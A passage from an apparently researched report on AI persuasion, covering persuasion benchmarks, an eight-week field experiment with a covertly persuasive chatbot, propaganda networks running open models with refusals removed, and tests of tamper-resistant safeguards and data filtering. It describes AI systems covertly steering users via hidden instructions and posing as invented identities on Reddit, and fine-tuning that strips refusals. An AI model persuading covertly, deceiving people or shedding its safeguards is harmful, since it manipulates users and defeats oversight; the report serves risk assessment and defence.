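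Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each averaged more than 30, significantly more than the other nine models. All four also rank high on a public leaderboard of general capability. GPT-5.4 ranked second among the tested models on that leaderboard but was not in the high-scoring group. Yue and colleagues suggest that its post-training or safety constraints may explain its lower score.

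Differences between models in this test are more informative than the absolute scores. The judge's instructions were not to give a zero lightly, and to count even one extra sentence of sympathy if the model had planned it. One of the most common "strategies" was hiding a goal behind a neutral manner, which the set-up practically required. After the researchers adjusted for each rater's scoring habits, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings was only 0.46. The user was also simulated, and DeepMind's human study found that models manipulate simulated users much more often than they manipulate real people.

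Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, asked whether models that sound persuasive also argue well. On their platform, PERSUASIO, 13 computer science students and nine AI set-ups held 192 debates about government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. The set-ups used three older models, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each on its own and with two kinds of additional software. The platform records the claims each side has committed to, and a debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. Separately, 3,234 people read pairs of short excerpts and chose the speaker who argued more persuasively.

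Readers ranked all nine AI set-ups above all 13 students. Under the formal rules, a student came first, and students took five of the top ten places (the paper's text gives the number as six, but its table lists five). The two set-ups that readers found most persuasive, both of which could look up arguments in a database, fell to 13th and 14th place under those rules. Adding features that make a model sound more convincing evidently doesn't always help it defend a position.

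Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models performed substantially worse by formal standards. The models lost much of their lead but still did better than the average student. Their average place was 8.0, compared with 13.9 for the students, who filled all of the bottom eight places. The formal ranking is also a doubtful measure of logic, because each model judged whether it had conceded, so a model that never reported conceding could avoid losing however bad its arguments were.

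Neither ranking measured whether anyone changed their mind. A benchmark that scores rewritten texts has the same limitation, because its scoring model was trained on similar judgments by readers. Training a model to do well on this benchmark might make its writing more polished without improving its arguments or increasing its effect on opinion.

### What to report before releasing an open model

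A developer about to publish a model's weights needs to know what modified copies could do as well as how the original behaves. The most useful addition to an ordinary benchmark is therefore to test a second version of the model without refusal training. Training that version to be as persuasive as possible would make this a worst-case test. For both versions, the report should state how often the model attempted to persuade and how often those attempts succeeded. It should count responses that correct the claim or change the subject as refusals.

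Suppose, using invented figures, that the released version supports a false claim in 20% of cases and convinces the listener in 85% of those. The version without refusals supports the claim in 98% of cases and convinces the listener in 70% of those. The released version would score 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17, and the version without refusals would score 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69. Publishing only the first score would hide most of the risk. The second version's lower success rate would not mean it was less able, because it also attempted the harder cases.

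Evaluators should report results separately for each task, because an average could hide strong political persuasion if the model refuses to run a scam. The tasks should also match the misuse of concern. MakeMePay is relevant to fraud but has little bearing on influence campaigns, for which a test of opinion change would be more useful. Dementaviciute and colleagues also recommend reporting general capability alongside persuasion, so that readers can see whether a higher persuasion score reflects more than greater general capability.

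People can label a sample of conversations to check whether the judge recognises refusals, false claims and manipulative tactics. The sample should include conversations with the modified version, which may behave in ways the judge has rarely seen. Even if the judge's labels match the human ones, an experiment with human listeners is needed to show whether the model persuades people.

Such an experiment has to be fairly large. With about 1,100 people per model, as in the *Science* comparison of two Qwen versions, it could detect a gain of 3 points but not 1. A developer could run the automated benchmarks on every version first, then run the human experiment only on the few that look most persuasive. The developer should use several tasks to choose those versions, since the benchmarks disagree most about the strongest models.

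## Evidence from outside the laboratory

Laboratory experiments and benchmarks start with a listener already in the conversation. In ordinary life, a chatbot has to wait for the right topic to come up or find someone willing to discuss it. A field experiment published in November 2026 found that very little persuasion remained under those conditions.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

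In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot app much like ChatGPT and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Only 4,423 enrolled. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the app and could import their preferences from other chatbots. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups.

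In the covert group (1,422 people), the assistant argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It had hidden instructions to wait until a conversation turned to a topic such as jobs, money or automation, then make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. The overt group (632 people) used an unmodified assistant for the eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on UBI, as in a typical survey experiment. The control group (1,106 people) received no persuasion.

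The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. They expected it to be an easy case for covert persuasion.

| Movement towards the side argued | Covert, over eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points in an imagined vote on $1,500 a month | 1 | 21 |

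One overt conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.000 to 0.069 standard deviations). Its effect on the imagined vote could be anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

The app used DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, by default. Participants could switch to Claude Sonnet 5, but only 28% did so during the eight weeks. The result is therefore relevant to anyone who might build a covertly persuasive app on a downloaded model.

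### Why the covert effect was so small

Many people in the covert group never received the message. The assistant raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and after five weeks the message had reached a third of the group. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggestions for economic topics to everyone's app, which raised the share reached to 60% by the end.

Low exposure explains only a factor of about two in the difference between the covert and overt effects. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the assistant influenced only people who heard the argument, its average effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. The overt conversation's effect was still about five times as large.

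The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Many people had heard them some time before the final survey, while the overt group answered immediately after its conversation. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 standard deviations. This comparison is only suggestive, because people's own behaviour determined who was in it.

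Part of the tenfold gap may therefore be temporary. In the first *Science* experiment, a little over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the overt effect faded as quickly, it would fall to about 0.13 standard deviations, still almost four times the covert effect. A second survey planned for four weeks later would have tested this, but the researchers cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

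It is less clear whether mentioning UBI more often would have made the assistant more persuasive. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many chances each person would give the assistant to bring up UBI. The third of people predicted to give the most chances had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third predicted to give the fewest, but the persuasion had no greater effect on them. Even if the effect grew in proportion to the number of conversations, though, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too little for the experiment to detect reliably.

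A subtle slant can shift opinions when people are already discussing the subject. In an earlier test on the same app, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with an assistant that took either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

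Pushing harder would have had drawbacks. Even with such restrained instructions, the covert group rated the app as slightly more biased and slightly more intent on persuading them (by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not send significantly fewer messages during the study.

### What persuasion post-training might add

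Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions, so their experiment does not show what persuasion post-training would do. In the *Science* experiments, the reward model gave the small Llama model a 51% gain. If we assume that post-training would similarly raise the covert effect by half, the effect would be 0.034 × 1.5 = 0.051 standard deviations, about a seventh of the effect of one overt conversation with an ordinary model. Replacing 0.034 with the top of its confidence interval would give about 0.10, still less than a third of the overt effect.

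The real gain could be smaller, because a reward model choosing among several drafts has little to choose between when the argument is only two sentences long. It could also be larger if training taught the model to steer conversations towards the topic. Reaching everyone in the covert group instead of about half would double the average effect, which is more than the assumed gain in persuasive skill would add.

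But steering is also easier to notice. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and newspapers soon reported it.

The researchers also paid participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. An operator who downloads a persuasive open-weight model would still have to find an audience, by attracting users to an app or by approaching people by text message or on social networks.

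### The attention bottleneck

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part and argues that getting someone's attention is much harder. A simple formula shows why this matters:

people persuaded = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text with voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

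If a campaign texted a million voters and got the same response, 17,000 would reply. If all of their conversations were as effective as the overt one about UBI, which added 21 supporters per 100 people, the campaign would gain about 3,600 supporters, or 0.36% of the people it contacted. If only those who stayed for an hour were persuaded at that rate, it would gain between about 360 and 710. An hour is a strict requirement, since conversations in the *Science* experiments averaged nine minutes, so a realistic number of full conversations is somewhere between these two cases. But 21 points is probably far too high for a contest between well-known candidates.

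If persuasion post-training raised the effect per conversation by half, 3,600 supporters would become 5,400. Raising the reply rate from 1.7% to about 2.6% would achieve the same, and a campaign might manage that by choosing its recipients better.

Other figures suggest that few people want to discuss politics with a chatbot. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to do so. Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues show that in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterms, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. People who do raise politics are probably more engaged than average, and their opinions tend to be harder to change.

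Fake accounts on social networks also have to compete for attention. When X announced that it had found Chinese bots stirring up opposition to data centres, Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, looked for their posts. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he identified at least 59 of the accounts, none of which had received any engagement. X had probably suspended them before they could gather followers.

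Attention also limits how much money AI can save. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48–75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. If persuasion post-training raised the effect per conversation by half and nothing else changed, the cost would fall to $32–50. Using a free open-weight model instead of a paid service would probably save much less, because generating text is likely a small part of the total cost.

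### Are small effects harmless?

Simon, Tadepalli and Linch (2026) all doubt that AI persuasion has large effects at present. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments, and places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional persuader.

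Some of the evidence for this view is weaker than it looks. Tadepalli points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of the $187 million or more that midterm campaigns spent on AI-generated advertisements, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is a reason to doubt that the advertisements had a large effect. But the advertisements were not conversations, polls can be wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a half-point gain for the Republicans.

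A small shift can still decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. If a candidate trails by 10,000 votes, about 5,000 voters would have to switch from the opponent, because each switch changes the margin by two. At $48–75 each, they would cost $240,000–375,000, which many campaigns and any hostile government could afford. Finding enough people who would listen would be harder. Even if every million text messages won 3,600 new supporters, which is a generous assumption, the campaign would have to contact about 1.4 million people.

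A covert assistant would help such a candidate less than the experiment's average effect suggests. The researchers had the assistant argue against each participant's own view, whereas a campaign wants to move everyone in the same direction, and some users already agree with the campaign.

The average effect is the wrong measure for fraud and recruitment, where a few successes can be enough. If a scammer messages a million people and 17,000 reply, defrauding one in a thousand of those who reply produces 17 victims. An opinion survey would barely detect an effect that small, but the scam could still make a lot of money. OpenAI has found scam networks using ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. A violent group may need only a handful of recruits. But persuasion post-training that rewards changes in political opinion may not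 make a model much better at fraud or recruitment, since models that do well on one persuasion benchmark often do badly on another.

Covert persuasion has also worked outside the laboratory at least once. Linch reports that Zurich researchers secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds, and some used invented identities, such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. This is strong evidence that laboratory persuasion can carry over to people who don't know they are talking to an AI. But it doesn't refute the argument about attention, because people on that forum have asked others to challenge their views.

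These doubts concern present models. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI persuasion is well within the human range today but reasonably likely to exceed it soon. A model that was better at starting and sustaining conversations would also ease the bottleneck. The experiments on persuasion post-training rewarded only changes in a listener's opinion, not these skills.

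### Influence operations that run open models

Propagandists run open-weight models themselves. The best-documented case is CopyCop, a covert Russian network also known as Storm-1516. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 websites the network set up in 2025, many disguised as local newspapers. The security company's analysts believe that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. According to the *Washington Post* and the US Treasury, the GRU also pays for Dougan's AI servers.

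The analysts conclude that CopyCop probably uses versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B that other people had modified to remove refusals. As evidence, they cite leftover model output in published articles, including a statement of when the model's knowledge ended, and a login page for a self-hosted chatbot on a server linked to Dougan. During an interview with French television, Dougan's screen also showed a script that called software for running models locally.

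The models mainly rewrite news from other outlets, which fills the websites and makes them look established. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or been mentioned on social media. Those stories rely on deepfakes, forged documents and supposed whistleblowers. The analysts think that Dougan and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, prepare them. Influencers then spread the stories, and Recorded Future reports that such content regularly attracts high engagement, but this is weak evidence of how persuasive Llama's rewritten articles are.

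High engagement does not necessarily change votes either. Shortly before the German election of February 2025, Recorded Future (2025) judged that CopyCop and other Russian operations had very likely not meaningfully altered voters' behaviour. The CopyCop network has continued to operate, and Clemson's Media Forensics Hub has since published a report on the network's stories about Hungary's 2026 election.

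Running uncensored models may also have made CopyCop's work sloppier. One article ended with a note from the model about the aims of its rewrite. Recorded Future suggests that removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions. That is plausible, but accounts using ChatGPT have made similar mistakes, so careless operators may be the simpler explanation.

At a Moscow round table in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased and described asking the Russian state news agency TASS for articles on which to fine-tune them. This supervised fine-tuning for a pro-Russian viewpoint might save the operators some prompting, but it would not select the articles that change readers' minds. Recorded Future does not report that the training took place.

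Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, identified a second network of at least 686 automated accounts on X that posed as conservatives and replied to real users' posts about American elections. The accounts appear to have used ChatGPT at first, since one introduced itself as a language model trained by OpenAI. By June 2024 some were calling themselves Dolphin, a smaller uncensored model, according to NBC News' *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*. The operators had apparently switched to a model that would not refuse their requests and that OpenAI could not monitor.

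The Chinese company GoLaxy may have had more ambitious plans. *The GoLaxy Documents*, an archive from the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security, covers how the company collects data, profiles individuals and spreads propaganda with AI. The Record describes the documents as plans for AI personas engineered to win people's trust. An opinion essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) adds that GoLaxy's public platform works with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. But a covert campaign may use a different system, and profiling people is different from training a model to persuade them. Personal information also added little to persuasion in the *Science* experiments.

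In all these cases, the known or likely benefit of the open model was that it produced text cheaply, without refusals or monitoring. None of the reports documents operators training a model to be more persuasive. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) suggested that a propagandist might adapt a smaller model specifically for persuasion, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no publicly documented case of an influence operation doing so.

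Broader surveys of influence operations also find clearer gains in output than in persuasion. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reports that AI has made these campaigns faster and larger, but describes much of the result as "AI slop". *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports improvements in quality as well as quantity, though it is still unclear whether the campaigns change public opinion.

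If most operators only want cheap text, they would choose an open model whether or not it had been post-trained to persuade. Restricting persuasive fine-tuning would do little about CopyCop, whose operators could keep using the Llama models they already have.

### What providers' threat reports can't show

OpenAI and Anthropic publish regular reports on influence operations that have used their models. The investigations behind these reports start from the companies' own records of accounts and conversations, so they can't cover anyone who runs a downloaded model.

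AI companies can learn a lot about influence campaigns from activity on their own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used invented journalists and a fake think tank. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that the Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. Those updates helped link Russia to campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to it. OpenAI would not have seen them if the operatives had used a model on their own computers.

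Even when an operation uses ChatGPT, OpenAI may see only part of it. OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. But according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, OpenAI's models had not produced the content of the institute's website, and 34 of 36 sampled articles were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes another Russian operation, which made videos with other companies' AI tools.

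We therefore can't estimate from the reports what share of influence operations use open models. If a provider reports fewer operations than the year before, propagandists may have given up on AI, or they may have moved to models they run themselves. The same problem affects Tadepalli's observation that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report gained traction with real audiences. It is good evidence about those five, but the sample could not have included operators who avoided ChatGPT.

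Social networks, journalists and independent researchers can find some of the operations that providers miss, but often only because the operators made a mistake. In *Swarms of AI bots can sway people’s beliefs*, Menczer recalls discovering more than a thousand bots that promoted cryptocurrency scams, which were detectable because they had posted ChatGPT's refusals. An uncensored model would leave fewer such clues, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless operators. Still, a campaign that reached millions of people would be hard to hide completely, because its posts and accounts would be visible whichever model it used. Private conversations and small-scale fraud are easier to miss.

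Post-training for persuasion would be harder still to detect. Investigators might work out from leftover text that a campaign used Llama, as they did with CopyCop, but a more persuasive message could also come from better instructions or a newer model. Investigators would probably need the model, its training data or a witness to establish that the operators had trained it to persuade. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried this.

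## Tests of safeguards built into open models

CopyCop probably relies on copies of Llama that other people had modified to remove refusals. A developer can't monitor or withdraw models that people have downloaded, but it can try to build safeguards into the weights that are harder to remove. Researchers have mostly tested such safeguards on dangerous scientific knowledge and plainly harmful requests, so it is unclear how much they would limit persuasion.

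### Refusing, resisting and not knowing

Refusal training, the usual safeguard, uses examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals. It changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so further training can bring the answers back. Tse and colleagues note that even fine-tuning on common, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. A hosted model needs to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest, but an open model would also have to keep refusing after other people had trained it further.

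Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's safeguards hard to remove. In one approach, the developer simulates attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights so that the attempts fail. Another, circuit breaking, disrupts the internal signals that the model produces when it processes a dangerous topic. Related "unlearning" methods try to suppress the model's knowledge of such topics, but according to Tse and colleagues, they tend to hide it rather than remove it. Ideally, undoing the safeguard would take almost as much work as training a new model, and the protected model would be as useful as before for everything else.

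In data filtering, the developer removes text about a dangerous subject before pre-training so that the model never learns it. If this succeeds, the model knows little about the subject, learns it slowly when somebody tries to teach it, and does as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. It may still try to answer questions about the missing subject. In one experiment, a model trained without medical text described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

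### How TamperBench measures durability

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of open models' refusals. It covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. Two are harmless fine-tuning, such as a company might use to adapt a model to its own work. The other seven are deliberate attempts to undo the model's refusals.

After the tampering, the researchers give the model harmful requests and score its answers from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and a specific, convincing answer scores close to 1. They also ask it 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and count only tampering that lowers its MMLU-Pro score by 10% or less, for example from 50% to 45%.

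Without this condition, a broken model could look dangerous. When the researchers searched only for the highest harmfulness score, Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model might agree to help with anything but give answers of little practical use.

For each model and kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 variations and reported the most harmful result. This matters because a defence can look strong if its designers test it only against a poorly chosen attempt. Casper and colleagues observe that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands of harmful training examples or more. They add that when other researchers test these defences, even the best last for only several hundred training steps (small adjustments to the weights).

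### No model reliably kept its refusals

All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the most effective tampering. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defence scored 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test, in which Llama 3 70B reached 0.93. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by much less.

The developers' own post-training had no consistent effect on scores after tampering. The post-trained Qwen3 models generally scored slightly lower than the versions with only pre-training, but the post-trained Llama models scored higher. Both Llama versions refused about equally often after tampering, and the post-trained one seems to have scored higher because it wrote better answers.

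Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added defences. The most resistant version, which used a method called TAR, lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before tampering, it answered only about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the original. About 8 points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would get about 10% right. Few people would download a model this weak when the original is also available.

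Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, to three models. On two of the models, four of the defences changed the average harmfulness score after deliberate tampering by no more than 0.04. Two other defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro results to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing, yet the models' harmfulness scores still averaged at least 0.70.

Defences did better against a much weaker attempt, which used little training and only 2% harmful examples. One defence, tuned against that attempt, lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama 3 8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. This might help a company whose training data happens to contain a few harmful examples, but it would not stop a propagandist, who could train the model for longer and on a larger share of harmful examples.

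### Filtering lasts longer

TamperBench has so far tested only refusals, so its results don't apply to models that never learned the dangerous knowledge. The evidence for those models is more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed training documents that contained terms linked to biological weapons, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The stricter filter removed 8–9% of documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the total computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

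The researchers then trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing material. The filtered models still did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about that material. They withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best defences added after pre-training.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not very many, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. They expect collecting good training material to be the greater obstacle. They used documents and test questions that other researchers had assembled as a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge, and these had cost over $200,000 to produce. Another important limitation of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation.

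Rathi and Radford (2026) made filtering more precise in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, while trying to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computation to about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is promising for developers of models much larger than these.

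Refusal training also worked better on the filtered model. After the same training, it declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more of the other questions. A developer could therefore combine filtering with refusal training.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also removed medical documents, but used some of them during pre-training to make the model worse at predicting such text. They then measured how many tokens of medical text each model needed to predict it as well as an unfiltered model.

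| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest model size, suppression during pre-training multiplied the retraining needed by about 20, while unlearning afterwards multiplied it by only 1.5. But 2.09 million tokens of retraining is only 0.01% of the model's pre-training data, and every model eventually caught up.

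These numbers seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering alone withstood 300 million tokens of retraining. Most likely, the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its style and common terms, which probably takes far less training than learning enough facts to answer expert questions. The studies also differed in model size and subject. A claim that a safeguard withstands a certain amount of retraining therefore means little unless readers know which test defined failure.

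Filtering training data does not always work either. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which it was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and they suggest that the details of the filtering may matter a great deal. Some developers already rely on filtering for specialised models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes.

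### Why persuasion is hard to remove from a model

Medicine and virology have specialised vocabularies and facts that appear in a limited share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for such precise knowledge but not for tendencies, such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. Other researchers trained models on data without toxic text, and these models did not consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered data. Bengio and colleagues also report that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

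Persuasion fits neither category well. To argue for a sugar tax, a model needs facts about diabetes and prices, some idea of what might worry the listener, and the ability to write clearly. It could learn these from medical articles, economics textbooks and novels, so removing every political speech and advertisement would probably leave most of the ability intact. In the *Science* experiments, models were most persuasive when instructed to stress facts and evidence, which a developer would want to keep in the training data. A filter broad enough to make a model unpersuasive would probably also make it much less capable in general, because scores on one benchmark of opinion change closely track general capability.

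Filtering experiments also require a clear distinction between what to remove and what to keep. Glarou and Jaggi could remove medicine and check that the model still knew biology, and even then it lost some of that knowledge. For persuasion, the nearest subject worth keeping is explanation, and the same text often serves both purposes. For example, a paragraph about a successful sugar tax trial could appear in a textbook as an explanation or in a campaign leaflet to persuade voters.

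Even if a developer could identify and remove all the unwanted training material, the model might still learn the unwanted behaviour from what remained. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that an image generator trained without any unsafe pictures still produced unsafe output 16.6% of the time, presumably by combining what it had learned from safe ones. Further training on only safe pictures raised the rate to 25.3%. Image generators are very different from chatbots, but a language model trained on enough explanations and conversations could plausibly learn to persuade in a similar way.

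Making refusals permanent helps only if the model refuses in the first place, and a request for a one-sided argument about a sugar tax is legitimate. A developer could train its model to refuse all such requests, but then charities, students preparing for debates and people writing to their local council couldn't use it to write their arguments. TamperBench would not measure this problem because it scores answers to clearly harmful requests.

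Tamper resistance would also not stop the method that worked best in the *Science* experiments, choosing among drafts with a reward model, because that method does not change the persuading model's weights. Nor would it prevent users from getting a similar gain by telling the model to stress facts and evidence. It could at most block methods that retrain the persuading model itself, such as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the model would keep the persuasive ability it had on release.

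### Could developers target deception instead?

A more modest aim would be to allow ordinary argument but make it harder to train a model to deceive, impersonate or exploit people. Wei and colleagues call some persuasive tactics misaligned, including false promises, threats, impersonating an authority and making the listener dependent. If somebody asks for messages in which a fake bank official frightens a confused pensioner into moving money, a model can identify the request as fraud and refuse it with very little effect on legitimate users. Such a safeguard is also easier to test, because checking whether a model invented evidence does not require measuring anyone's opinion.

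This is the best case for building a persuasion safeguard into the weights, and such a safeguard is reasonable to pursue. But current methods would probably make only a limited difference. Training a model to refuse fraud is the same kind of safeguard that failed in TamperBench. Filtering the training data also looks doubtful if O'Brien and colleagues are right about propensities, because lying takes little specialised knowledge. The small model that invented a confession in the Old Bailey trials needed to know only what would convince a juror. Removing everything about scams would also make a model worse at warning people about them.

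Rathi and Radford are more optimistic. They expect their filtering results to extend to shaping a model's character or reducing dangerous tendencies, though they have not tested this. They name disinformation campaigns among the things models should not be able to help with, but they chose medicine for their experiments because it is easier to measure in small models.

Whether a message is deceptive also often depends on facts outside the text. "I'm a nurse, and I see this on my ward every week" is a lie if a bot posts it, but the model's input may not show whether the line is for a bot, a nurse or a novel. Targeting of vulnerable people can also be hard to detect from the text, because the operator can choose the recipients and each message may look harmless by itself. The operator can also give the model the recipients' details in the conversation, where filtering offers no protection.

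Making a model resist training on harmful arguments would not be enough either. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on arguments about harmless topics, and it then began to argue for some plainly harmful claims. A safeguard would have to prevent this while still allowing a company to train a model for harmless persuasion, such as selling shoes.

### The missing test

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a safeguard designed to stop people from training an open model to persuade or deceive. Wei and colleagues provide the closest evidence, but neither their clean conversations nor their penalties would restrain someone who trains the model to change beliefs by any means.

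*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that apparently makes a model harder to persuade, not less persuasive. The stated aim was to reduce models' vulnerability to persuasion, and the method reduced shifts of opinion by up to 62.36% without harming general capabilities. It might help an AI assistant resist a manipulative chatbot, but it would not protect a person talking to the same chatbot.

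A proper test would give a protected model and an ordinary copy the same persuasion post-training, then compare how quickly each begins to deceive. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ordinary copy fabricates evidence in half its conversations after 100 training steps, and the protected one reaches that rate only after 2,000. The safeguard would have made the necessary training 20 times longer, about the same as the best result in *DETER*. Researchers would also have to check that the protected model could still argue honestly, and that it had not become worse at everything, as the most resistant model in TamperBench had.

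Even a twentyfold increase might not deter anyone if the training were cheap to begin with. With simulated listeners, the extra cost would be mainly computing power. If every step needed new conversations with people, the same increase could make the training too expensive for all but the richest operators.

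## Controls on release, fine-tuning and modified models

Safeguards inside a model's weights would at best make persuasion post-training more expensive. Companies and governments can also place controls on the developer who publishes the model, the companies that fine-tune it for customers, the websites that share modified copies, and whoever uses it on the public. Only the developer can act before outsiders have a copy.

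### Testing the worst case before release

A developer cannot take back published weights, so it needs to know in advance what modified copies could do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of recent open models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates describe only the released version, so before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained their own copy, as an attacker might, to be as dangerous as they could make it.

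The researchers imagined a skilled team that could gather specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. First they trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities largely intact. Then they gave it tools such as a web browser and trained it further on biology or on hacking exercises.

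One biology test shows why a worst-case test has to remove refusals. The released gpt-oss scored zero on questions about creating biological threats because it always refused to answer, while the retrained copy did better than human experts. The copy still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and the extra training barely improved its hacking. The original had never refused the hacking exercises, and it failed them mostly for general reasons such as poor time management.

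Overall, the retrained copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached that level in either subject.

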